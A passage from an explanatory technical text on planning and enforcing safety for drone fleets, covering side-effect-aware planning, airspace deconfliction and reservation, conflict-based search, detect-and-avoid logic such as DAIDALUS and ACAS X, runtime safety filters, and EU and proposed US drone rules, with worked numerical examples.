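Klassen and colleagues say that one limit of the method is its assumption that others wait their turn. A drone could therefore block a landing pad for most of its flight without penalty, as long as it left by the end. For the same reason, the score cannot keep two drones apart in the air.

The method also considers only the next goal. Suppose a depot has one spare battery, and two drones will each need it, one after the other. A plan that leaves the battery in place gets a perfect score because whichever drone goes next could use it, even though they cannot both have it.

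The planner also protects only the goals on its list, and may disrupt other goals to preserve the listed ones. It needs a model detailed enough to represent the harm, such as one with a fact for whether a vase is broken. Klassen and colleagues add that someone could reverse the method to find plans that restrict other agents as much as possible.

### Forbidding harm or minimising it

If the truck's owner forbids any plan that blocks an animal's goal, the truck has to stay where it is, because every route to the factory blocks at least one. A planner that instead minimises the number of blocked goals sends the truck by a route that blocks one. Such a planner always finds a plan if the truck's goal is reachable, which is useful when the harm is an inconvenience but dangerous when it is more serious.

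Weights can't remove that danger. Many minor goals can together outweigh one agent's goal of reaching a hospital, because the weight on that goal, like any finite penalty, may be too small. If every plan blocks the agent from reaching the hospital, the planner will still choose one, whatever the weight.

Klassen and colleagues' compilations penalize side effects but not ordinary actions, so the planner will take a detour of any length to avoid one side effect. It will never give up its own goal, however. Avoiding side effects therefore ranks below the goal, as restore does in Weld and Etzioni's scheme. They ranked dont-disturb above the goal, and separation between aircraft needs that higher rank because it must be maintained even if the planner then can't reach its goal.

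An engineer can use hard constraints and a side-effect score in the same planner. The planner first rules out every plan that would endanger someone, then uses the score to choose among the rest. A drone would never enter another drone's protected space to save time, and after its delivery it would move off the landing pad so that the next drone could use it.

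## How are flights planned so that aircraft stay apart?

Two drones whose routes cross are in no danger if one has left the crossing well before the other arrives. A planner therefore has to test separation on two whole trajectories, in space and time. Sow, Wzorek and colleagues (2026), in *Multi UAVs Preflight Planning in a Shared and Dynamic Airspace*, write the constraint for drones *i* and *j* as

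$$\forall t:\quad \mathrm{dist}\big(p_i(t),\,p_j(t)\big) > r_i + r_j + \gamma$$

where *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the position of drone *i* at time *t*, *r*ᵢ is its radius, and γ is a safety buffer. If both drones have a radius of 1 metre and the buffer is 118 metres, their centres must stay more than 120 metres apart for as long as both are in the air.

Deconfliction changes planned routes, heights or times until every pair of flights meets this constraint. It is easiest before take-off, when a drone can wait on the ground with almost no downside and the planner has minutes to find a solution. Collision avoidance in flight handles any conflicts that remain.

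### Reserving blocks of airspace

Preflight deconfliction often works like a booking system. *SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020) defines an *operation volume* as a list of regions and times. The drone must stay in region *R*₁ from time *T*₁ until *T*₂, then in *R*₂ until *T*₃, and so on. An airspace manager records every approved volume and approves a new one only if none of its regions overlaps a region reserved for another drone at the same time.

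In the safety proof, the manager's record starts with no overlapping volumes. Approving a request can't create an overlap, because the manager checks for one first, and releasing a volume only shrinks the reserved space. Each drone stays within a volume no larger than the one on record, so no two drones can be in the same place at the same time.

Two separate volumes can still almost touch. To keep drones at least 120 metres apart, each volume has to include a 60-metre margin around the places where its drone might be.

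Hsieh and colleagues also prove that every request succeeds if the operator delays the flight long enough. This holds only if the route avoids the places where other drones end their flights, because in their model a drone occupies its last region forever. Otherwise, two drones with destinations too close together could block each other permanently.

The safety proof assumes that no drone leaves its volume. Hsieh and colleagues use simulated flights to work out volumes that a quadcopter or a fixed-wing aircraft has a low probability of leaving, but this does not guarantee that the assumption holds. In their simulations, an aggressive strategy for reserving space was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as a conservative one, but it gave the manager two to five times as much work.

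### Deciding which drone yields

When the manager rejects a request, someone still has to find a better route. Conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2012, finds routes for all the drones together.

This example uses the same map of fifteen cells, but C2 has reopened. Each cell is 100 metres wide, and a drone takes 10 seconds to cross into the next one. Drone 1 is at A2 and must reach E2. Drone 2 has finished with the roof at C3 and must land at C1. Drones in adjacent cells are 100 metres apart, which is too close, while drones in diagonally neighbouring cells are 141 metres apart. A drone can hover, and it leaves the airspace once it has landed.

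1. **Plan each drone alone.** Both fly straight to their destinations. Drone 1 takes 40 seconds and drone 2 takes 20, a total of 60.
2. **Find the first conflict.** After 10 seconds, drone 1 is in B2 and drone 2 is in the adjacent cell, C2.
3. **Branch.** In one branch, drone 1 may not be in B2 at 10 seconds. In the other, drone 2 may not be in C2 at 10 seconds.
4. **Replan the drone with the new constraint.** In the first branch, drone 1 waits at A2 for 10 seconds. The total is now 70 seconds and there are no conflicts. In the second branch, drone 2 waits at C3. The total is also 70, but after 20 seconds both drones are in C2.
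5. **Stop at the cheapest plan without conflicts.** The first branch is the answer, since more constraints in the second branch could not bring its total below 70.

| | Start | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, planned alone | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 | |
| Drone 2, planned alone | C3 | C2 | C1 | | | |
| Drone 1, after yielding | A2 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |

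Branching never rules out a safe pair of plans, because in any such pair either drone 1 is not in B2 at 10 seconds or drone 2 is not in C2, so at least one branch still contains the pair. The search always continues from the branch with the lowest total, so the first pair it finds without conflicts has the lowest total of any safe pair.

However, a search that has to branch on 20 conflicts one after another could create 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. Enhanced conflict-based search saves time by accepting any solution within a set percentage of the lowest total. The basic method can also keep adding delays forever if no safe set of routes exists.

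A simpler method, prioritised planning, puts the drones in order and makes each one avoid the routes already planned. If drone 2 comes first in the example, the result is the same as before. If drone 1 comes first, it flies straight through and drone 2 has to get out of its way. Drone 2's quickest option is to wait at C3 for 10 seconds, move aside to B3, return to C3, and fly down to C1. This takes 50 seconds instead of 20 and raises the total from 70 to 90.

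### Measuring the margin

That last plan has a more serious problem. Between 10 and 20 seconds, drone 1 flies from B2 to C2 while drone 2 flies the other way, from C3 to B3. The drones are 141 metres apart before and after the move, but only 100 metres apart halfway through. A planner that checks the grid every 10 seconds would miss the smaller distance.

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is used to write rules about quantities that change continuously, such as distance, height or battery charge. Its "always" and "eventually" have time limits, so □₍₀,₂₀₎ means "at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds" and ◇₍₀,₆₀₎ means "at some moment from 0 to 60 seconds". PDDL3 can also set deadlines, but signal temporal logic has the advantage of a *robustness score*, which measures by how much a trajectory meets or breaks a rule.

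For the separation rule, the margin at each moment is the distance between the drones minus 120 metres. These are the margins during drone 2's sidestep:

| Time | 10 s | 12.5 s | 15 s | 17.5 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 141 m | 112 m | 100 m | 112 m | 141 m |
| Margin | +21 m | −8 m | −20 m | −8 m | +21 m |

The score of an "always" rule is its smallest margin, so this plan scores −20 metres. In the plan from conflict-based search, the drones never get closer than 141 metres, so it scores +21 metres. The distance between them could therefore shrink by up to 21 metres at any moment without breaking the rule. The plan is still safe if wind can push each drone 10 metres off course, since the distance could then shrink by at most 20 metres, but it is no longer safe if wind can push each drone 15 metres, since the distance could then shrink by 30.

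An "eventually" rule takes the largest margin instead, because one good moment is enough. Suppose drone 1 must also come within 10 metres of the customer in the first minute. Let *d* be the distance between the drones and *e* the distance from drone 1 to the customer. The score for both rules together is the smaller of the two:

$$\rho = \min\Big(\min_{0\le t\le 20}\big(d(t)-120\big),\ \max_{0\le t\le 60}\big(10-e(t)\big)\Big) = \min(21,\,10) = 10$$

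Drone 1 reaches the customer exactly after 50 seconds, so its largest margin is 10 metres.

A planner can require a minimum score or search for the trajectory with the highest one. But the combined score is hard to interpret when the rules use different units. If a third rule requires the battery to stay above 20% and the charge falls to 23%, the margin is 3 percentage points. The formula would treat this as smaller than a margin of 10 metres, although the two are not comparable. An engineer has to decide how many metres of separation are worth one percentage point of charge. This safety judgement is easy to overlook in the formula.

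### Searching over free periods

Adding time also makes the search larger. If a planner divides ten minutes into seconds, it has to consider each cell at 600 times. Safe-interval planning, which Mike Phillips and Maxim Likhachev published in 2011, reduces this number by grouping consecutive moments when a cell is free.

Suppose C2 is closed from 60 to 90 seconds. The planner needs only two entries for C2 in those ten minutes, one for the period before the closure and one for the period after it. Each entry records the earliest time the drone can arrive in that period. The planner can ignore later arrivals in the same period, because a drone that arrives early can hover until the later time and then make any move that a drone arriving later could make. This doesn't work for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

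If the drone is at B2 after 70 seconds and flies on immediately, it will enter C2 at 80 seconds, during the closure. If B2 stays free, the drone can instead wait there until 80 seconds, then fly on and enter C2 as the zone reopens. A drone already in C2 at 50 seconds has to leave before the closure begins.

### Planning for a thousand drones

Sow and colleagues combine safe intervals with prioritised planning for drone deliveries in a city. Each drone flies from a hub to a customer, waits there and flies back. The drones have different speeds, sizes and departure times, and some no-fly zones apply only for a few minutes.

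Their planner treats buildings and no-fly zones as hard constraints and other drones as soft ones. It ranks routes by how few conflicts they have and uses travel time only to break ties. It counts conflicts along the whole path between two grid points, so it could detect the sidestep in the example. But each conflict counts as one regardless of severity, whether it is a near miss or a direct collision.

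The complete method, DTAPP-IICR, has two stages:

1. It plans a round trip for each drone, starting with the earliest departure. These first routes may conflict.
2. It picks a group of about ten drones around a conflict, removes their routes, and plans them again one at a time. If any drone in the group can't find a route, the old routes return. The method repeats this until no conflicts remain or time runs out.

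The first ordering depends only on departure time, although Sow and colleagues describe it as one of urgency. In this ordering, a medical delivery that leaves at 10:05 comes after a pizza delivery that leaves at 10:00.

The first test of the method used a grid of 100 by 100 by 10 one-metre cells, with obstacles in 5% of the grid. With 100 drones, the method took an average of 13 seconds to find a solution. Prioritised planning that treated other drones as hard obstacles took 223 seconds.

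In the largest comparison, with up to 1,000 drones and an eight-minute limit, the new method solved every problem. Prioritised planning failed beyond 250 drones, and conflict-based search handled only small fleets. Enhanced conflict-based search did better than both but worse than the new method. The comparison covered only outbound flights and included no temporary no-fly zones. Sow and colleagues had to write their own versions of the two conflict-based methods because the original code was unavailable.

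The city test was harder. It used a map of 400 by 400 by 25 cells, three hubs, and 20 scenarios for each setting, with a limit of 20 minutes:

| Drones | Method | No temporary zones | Two zones | Four zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Prioritised planning | 50% solved | 15% | 5% |
| 50 | DTAPP-IICR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | Prioritised planning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | DTAPP-IICR | 100% (401 s) | 100% (510 s) | 100% (490 s) |
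| 500 | Prioritised planning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | DTAPP-IICR | 100% (981 s) | 89% (1,076 s) | 30% (1,195 s) |

The 89% can't be exact, since 20 scenarios only allow multiples of 5%. The fall to 30% is probably due more to the time limit than to a lack of space. Four zones covered at most 0.2% of the airspace, but with 200 drones they added about a fifth to the planning time. With 500 drones, the method already needed 981 of the 1,200 seconds without any zones, so another fifth would use up nearly all the rest. Sow and colleagues expect a longer limit to help, and operators who file flights early could allow one.

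The published algorithm also has a safety gap. It lets a drone wait in a cell until the cell's next safe interval begins, but each safe interval is as long as possible, so the cell is closed for the whole time between two intervals. A drone in C2 at 50 seconds could therefore stay there throughout the closure. The algorithm's final test counts only conflicts between drones, so it would not detect this. The researchers' program may include the missing check, but their claim that the planner strictly enforces no-fly zones depends on that check.

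The planner also uses a shortcut that roughly halves the planning time. It looks only at neighbouring cells that lie towards the goal, and considers the others only if there are none. This can make the planner miss a route, although Sow and colleagues say it never does. Suppose a drone that can't change height meets a wall three cells wide, with the goal directly behind it. The planner tries a step to one side. From there, stepping back to where it was counts as moving towards the goal, so the planner never considers a second step outwards, which would take the drone past the wall. In open air the drone can usually climb over, and the high success rates suggest that this mistake is rare.

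The simulated drones flew at constant speeds of at most 5 metres per second, and the planner knew in advance when each zone would open and close. The results show that planning for hundreds of drones is feasible under these conditions, but not how well the routes would work in wind or if the police closed a street after take-off.

### Lanes or free routes?

All the methods so far let each drone take any unoccupied route. The alternative is a fixed network of one-way lanes, much like the streets in Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic law. An operator reserves a time slot on each lane.

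Lanes make the checks much simpler. If every drone flies at 10 metres per second and has to stay 120 metres behind the next, a lane can accept one drone every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour. A planner has to check a new flight only against the drones just before and after it on each lane, so a route of ten lanes takes 20 comparisons. With free routing and 1,000 other flights, the planner may have to compare the new route with all of them.

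This simplicity depends on equal speeds. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second follows one flying at 10 metres per second into a lane 1.2 kilometres long. The slower drone takes 120 seconds to reach the end. To still be 120 metres behind at that point, the faster drone has to enter 66 seconds after it instead of 12. With mixed speeds, the network needs separate lanes for different speeds, or every drone has to fly at the speed of the slowest.

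Lanes also make trips longer. On a square grid of lanes, a diagonal trip is 41% longer than a straight line, and one-way lanes can add more. The extra distance may put some customers out of range of a battery-powered drone. Closing a lane also stops all the traffic on it until the planner finds another route through the network, while a drone that can fly any route may only need a small detour.

Free routing therefore suits quiet airspace, where conflicts are rare and lanes would mostly add needless detours. Lanes make more sense near a busy hub, where many drones converge and would otherwise need constant replanning. A city could use both, with lanes around the hubs and free routes elsewhere.

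### Who checks the routes?

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2021/664 has governed drone traffic in U-space airspace since January 2023. Member states designate this airspace after assessing its risks. Before each flight there, the drone operator has to send its planned route to a certified service provider, which may authorise the flight only if it doesn't intersect another authorised flight in space and time. The authorisation also limits how far the drone may deviate from its route.

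Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority. Other requests are handled first come, first served. This order is easy to apply and prevents a large company from pushing aside a small one that booked earlier. It also makes flights somewhat less efficient. In the example with two drones, total flight time is 90 seconds if drone 1 books first and 70 if drone 2 does. DTAPP-IICR gains much of its advantage by changing the routes of several drones at once, but under these rules a later request can't displace an earlier one with the same priority.

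The United States has no equivalent system in force for routine flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules. The FAA can also approve certain flights under a 2024 law. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the agency used this power to let the company Skyways fly drones from Louisiana to an offshore oil platform.

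In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) explains that most operations would have to use an automated data service provider to keep aircraft apart. A separate Part 146 would regulate these providers. Each would need FAA certification and a further authorisation for every service it offers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Operators could also handle deconfliction themselves if they met the requirements, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

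| Task | EU U-space | Proposed US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decide where drones may use the system | Member state | FAA, which approves each operator's flying area |
| Check a new flight against others | Certified service provider | Certified service provider, or an operator that qualifies |
| Keep to the approved plan | Drone operator | Drone operator |
| Detect drones that leave their plan | Service provider, where the member state requires it | Service provider with authorisation for this service |

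TTP, a consultancy, warns in *FAA's BVLOS NPRM* that deconfliction loses much of its benefit if nobody monitors whether drones follow their plans. The proof by Hsieh and colleagues supports this, because it holds only while every drone stays inside its volume. The technical standard from ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, likewise combines conflict detection with a service that monitors how well flights conform to their plans overall.

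FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a government shutdown and a second round of public comments delayed the final US rules, which missed the president's deadline of 1 February 2026. In July, a Transportation Department official said that the final version would be very close to the published proposal. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by law, the rules were still under White House review, where they had been since 10 July.

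The second round of comments concerned crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that the proposal would generally give drones right of way over crewed aircraft. Drones would not have right of way when the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position electronically, when it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this. Many people objected that the rules would be confusing, or that it was impractical to expect pilots to give way to drones. Many supported wider use of devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, and some wanted to require them for crewed aircraft at low altitude. A smaller group opposed requiring more equipment on crewed aircraft and thought that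 drone operators should bear more of the cost.

Planners have difficulty accounting for an aircraft whose pilot files no route and broadcasts no position, because it doesn't appear in anyone's reservations. The proposal would require drones to detect and avoid such aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot would have to spot the drone and give way.

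## How are safety constraints enforced in flight?

In the deconflicted plan for the two drones, drone 1 waits at A2 for 10 seconds while drone 2 flies from C3 towards C1. If drone 2 sets off 10 seconds late, it reaches C2 just as drone 1 reaches B2, and the drones are 100 metres apart, less than the required 120. Wind or an aircraft that never filed a route can also make a safe plan unsafe.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against collisions in conventional aviation. The first is flight planning and airspace design. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. In the second layer, air traffic controllers and pilots keep aircraft apart during the flight. If that fails, the third layer, an onboard system, takes over in roughly the last minute before a possible collision.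 A drone without a pilot on board needs software for both the second and third layers, and must also check that it stays out of closed zones.

### Geofences and ICAROUS

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle must stay inside (a keep-in fence) or outside (a keep-out fence). ICAROUS, NASA's safety software for drones, monitors geofences and nearby traffic during flight. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe its second version in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*. It has four kinds of program:

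- Conflict monitors look for constraints that the drone is about to violate. They report how serious each conflict is, how soon the violation will happen and when it will be too late to prevent it.
- Conflict resolvers work out a new route that avoids one or more violations.
- Mission programs carry out the task, such as inspecting a roof.
- A decision maker reads the monitors' reports and starts the resolvers. It ignores the mission programs until every conflict is over.

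The geofence monitor checks whether the drone is inside a fence by drawing a line outwards from the drone's position and counting how often the line crosses the fence. An odd number means the drone is inside. The monitor also estimates how long the drone will take to reach a boundary. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a closed zone 30 metres away will reach it in three seconds.

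A monitor can suggest a simple manoeuvre that prevents the conflict it monitors for, but that manoeuvre may cause a different one. For example, a turn away from another drone could lead into a closed zone. The resolvers can include both fences and traffic when they plan a new route.

In one flight test at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team deliberately gave a drone a route through two closed road intersections, and ICAROUS steered it around both. In other tests, the drone avoided stationary and moving vehicles, although the team kept the moving ones at a different height for safety. These flights show that the system's parts work together, but not how often it would fail in busy airspace. ICAROUS can also respond only to problems it has a monitor for, and this version had none for a failing battery.

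### When are two aircraft too close?

The traffic monitor in ICAROUS uses DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software, to keep the drone *well clear* of other aircraft, which means far enough away that neither has to make an emergency manoeuvre. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle give the definition in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*. The default thresholds come from DO-365, a standard published by the US aviation organisation RTCA.

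Let **s** be the drone's horizontal position relative to the other aircraft and **v** its relative horizontal velocity. If both aircraft keep their course and speed, the time to their closest approach and their distance at that moment are

$$t_{\mathrm{cpa}} = -\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{cpa}} = \lVert \mathbf{s} + t_{\mathrm{cpa}}\mathbf{v}\rVert$$

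The definition doesn't apply its time limit to *t*cpa directly. It uses a slightly shorter time called modified tau, which reaches zero when the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{mod}} = \frac{4000^2 - \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}$$

This formula applies only while the aircraft are converging. They are no longer well clear if their heights differ by 450 feet or less and at least one of these conditions is true:

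- They are within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are flying level and directly towards each other, with the drone 300 feet higher. The drone flies at 80 feet per second and the aircraft at 160, so they close at 240 feet per second. Their horizontal distance at closest approach will be zero.

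| | Now | 25 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 16,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| Time to closest approach | 66.7 s | 41.7 s |
| Modified tau | 62.5 s | 35 s |
| Well clear? | Yes | No |

The aircraft therefore stop being well clear while they are still about 3 kilometres apart. DAIDALUS predicts this and calculates the ranges of headings, speeds, climb rates and heights, called *bands*, that would lead to it. If the drone could turn instantly, it would have to turn about 45 degrees now to pass more than 4,000 feet from the other aircraft, or about 62 degrees if it waited until they were 12,000 feet apart. It could instead climb just over 150 feet in the next 25 seconds.

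The drone's climb works only if the light aircraft stays level. If the light aircraft climbs at the same rate, the height difference remains 300 feet. According to NASA's documentation, DAIDALUS assumes that other aircraft do not manoeuvre. It recalculates the bands whenever it receives new positions, so it will detect the light aircraft's climb, but the drone will have less time to react. *Intelligent UAS Sense-and-Avoid Utilizing Global Constraints* proposes predicting other aircraft's paths from information such as local routes, terrain and weather.

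A sensor error of 10 feet per second in the other aircraft's speed puts its predicted position off by 600 feet after a minute. DAIDALUS can widen its bands to allow for such errors, and the engineer chooses how many standard deviations to cover. Narkawicz and colleagues let the software allow for less velocity error when the aircraft are far apart, because otherwise distant traffic would largely determine the settings. This reduces unnecessary alerts but gives less protection against an early error.

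The thresholds are not meant for the delivery drones over the town. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) excludes small drones flying below 400 feet. The ICAROUS traffic test used a much smaller protected zone, a cylinder 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high. ASTM's separate detect-and-avoid standard covers only drones avoiding crewed aircraft and leaves drones avoiding each other to future work.

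Some members of the RTCA committee doubted whether keeping well clear was enough without a separate collision avoidance function. They also objected that the committee had no formal safety analysis to guide its work. The FAA then set up a panel to determine when such equipment would be sufficient. NASA has formally verified DAIDALUS's core algorithms, but this doesn't show whether 4,000 feet and 35 seconds are the right thresholds.

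### Advisories computed in advance

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, whose rules inspired the definition of well clear. TCAS projects the paths of its own aircraft and a nearby one in straight lines. If the two would pass too close, it predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough separation.

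In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots followed its instructions. But it can fail when people don't behave as its designers assumed, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen. It also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and its many interacting rules are hard to change safely.

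The FAA supported the development of a replacement, ACAS X. ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each possible instruction in a table and picks the instruction with the lowest, rather than following rules written by hand. Engineers compute the table in advance from a Markov decision process, the model that Pynadath and Tambe used for their office assistants. They assign a very large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an instruction to the pilot, and an extra one to reversing an instruction.

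*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the calculation, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. In a small example with invented numbers, the sky is divided into height bands, and two aircraft collide if they are in the same band at the last step. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a climb instruction a penalty of 10. Without an instruction, the aircraft has a 50% chance of staying in its band, a 25% chance of drifting up one band and a 25% chance of drifting down one. With a climb instruction, it has an 80% chance of moving up one band and a 20% chance of staying where it is, because the pilot may be slow.

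These are the expected costs one step before the possible collision:

| Height relative to the other aircraft | No instruction | Climb | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same band | 500 | 210 | Climb |
| One band above | 250 | 10 | Climb |
| Two bands above | 0 | 10 | No instruction |

For the same band, climbing has an expected cost of 10 plus 20% of 1,000, or 210. The program then moves back another step and uses the best costs from this table. If the aircraft is two bands above with two steps left, it has a 25% chance of drifting down to a state with a cost of 10. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 2.5, compared with 10 for climbing, so waiting is better.

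In flight, ACAS X also has to allow for sensor errors. Suppose that, with one step left, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft is two bands above the other and a 10% chance that it is only one band above. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 25 (10% of 250), while climbing has a penalty of 10 in either case. ACAS X would therefore issue a climb instruction, even though none is needed in the more likely case.

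The real problem can need up to 10 million states. In 2012, a desktop computer took about 10 minutes to compute a table of 300 megabytes. The version for vertical manoeuvres keeps the table this small by recording only five variables: the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The on-board computer only has to look up and average the stored values, which it does once a second.

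If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one leads and sends the other a direction to avoid, which prevents both from choosing the same direction. After receiving "do not climb", for example, the second aircraft can choose any instruction that doesn't involve climbing.

ACAS X formally treats separation as a soft constraint, because it assigns even a collision a finite penalty. As a result, in a simplified version of the logic shown by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the system gives no instruction in the last five seconds before a collision, because it is too late for a manoeuvre to help and an instruction would only add to the total penalty. Engineers have to tune these penalties carefully, because if the penalty for alerting is too low, pilots will get so many alerts that they stop trusting them.

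The table also depends on how the engineers expect pilots to behave. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic designed on the assumption that pilots always obey can become less safe when they do not. ACAS X therefore models the pilot's response delay as a probability distribution.

Testing a system like this is difficult because near collisions are rare. If one happened in every billion encounters, engineers would need to simulate billions of ordinary encounters to measure the rate. They save time by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting the estimate for the difference. They also use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for the most likely ways the system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA accepted ACAS X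 as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, after simulations, 279 scripted encounters in the air and further work. A later nine-month evaluation with airline pilots led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software.

ACAS X makes better use of uncertain information than the well-clear rules do, but its decisions are harder to inspect. An engineer can check by hand why a modified tau of 35 seconds triggers an alert, but explaining one entry in the ACAS X table requires examining the penalties and probabilities used to compute it.

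### Always having a backup

DAIDALUS and ACAS X help an aircraft avoid other aircraft. A more general runtime monitor can enforce any constraint it can test on a predicted path.

Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to commands from human operators in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*. When an operator tells a drone to move right, the software predicts the drone's path and checks its distance from the ground and from other drones. If the move is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects it if no safe version exists. It also doesn't act on a command if it can't recognize the operator's words with enough confidence or if its information about nearby drones is too old. Nelson and colleagues have so far tested the software only in a laboratory.

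One of their limits may restrict the drone less than intended. The drone must stay within 5 metres of an anchor point, but the anchor moves with each new command, and a sideways command moves the drone at most 1 metre. Ten sideways commands could take it 10 metres from where it started without reaching the limit.

Checking the next move isn't always enough, because a safe move can lead into a trap. A drone may be outside a closed zone but flying too fast to stop before it. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) address this in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*. Their algorithm, gatekeeper, sits between the planner and the controller, which steers the vehicle. It repeats four steps:

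1. **Propose a trajectory.** The planner supplies the path it wants to follow over the next few seconds.
2. **Append a backup.** Gatekeeper follows the planner's path up to a chosen switching time, then adds a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover. The manoeuvre has to end in a state where a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.
3. **Verify.** It simulates the combined trajectory and checks that every state up to the end of the backup manoeuvre is safe. It does this for different switching times.
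4. **Commit or keep the old one.** If any combined trajectory passes, gatekeeper commits to the one that stays closest to the planner's path. If none passes, the vehicle continues along the last trajectory that did, including its backup.

Suppose a drone flies down a street at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. Its sensors show that the next 30 metres are clear, so gatekeeper can commit to flying on for two seconds and then braking. If the sensors show more clear space ahead half a second later, gatekeeper commits to a new trajectory with a later switching time. If they show a wall just beyond the 30 metres, no later switching time passes the check, and the drone stops in front of the wall as already planned.

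The vehicle stays safe because every committed trajectory ends somewhere safe, so it can always keep following the one it already has. Gatekeeper only has to simulate a few seconds to guarantee safety for all later times, provided that the first trajectory was safe and the model is correct.

### Slowing down near a boundary

A control barrier function limits the controls continuously instead of switching to a backup. Engineers choose a function *h* of the vehicle's state *x* that is positive or zero when the vehicle is safe and negative when it is not. At every moment, the control *u* must satisfy

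$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with *h*. The vehicle may therefore approach the boundary quickly while *h* is large, but it has to slow its approach as *h* gets smaller. At *h* = 0, the rate can't be negative, so *h* can't fall any further.

Suppose the drone is *d* metres from a wall and approaches it at speed *v*. Using the distance alone as *h* would ignore how long the drone takes to stop. A better choice subtracts the braking distance. If the drone can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, then

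$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 5}$$

If *a* is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/5. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the inequality becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

These are the limits for a drone flying at 10 metres per second:

| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
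| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the planner outputs a constant speed at 20 metres, the safety controller brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared instead. In general, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed control closest to the planner's.

The drone can always obey these limits because they require at most its maximum braking. But suppose a tailwind reduces that maximum to 4 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the drone now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall if it is 10 metres away. The function *h*, which was valid for the old braking limit, is no longer valid. Agrawal and Panagou note that finding a valid function is especially hard when there are several constraints and strict limits on the controls.

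### The 2025 experiment

Agrawal and Panagou compared gatekeeper with barrier functions and with a method that repeatedly searches for the best trajectory. In their simulation, a leader and two followers had to fly in formation past 24 weapons engagement zones, areas where a weapon could reach them. The vehicles could not stop, because their speed had to stay between 0.8 and 1.0 in the simulation's units.

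Braking was therefore not available as a backup. The researchers first computed a safe path for the leader, which took about 13 seconds. Each follower flew to one side of this path, and its backup was to join it.

| Method | Did any vehicle enter a zone? | Computing time for all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | No | 3.6 seconds |
| Barrier functions | Yes | 9.5 seconds |
| Repeated trajectory optimisation | Yes | 302.7 seconds |

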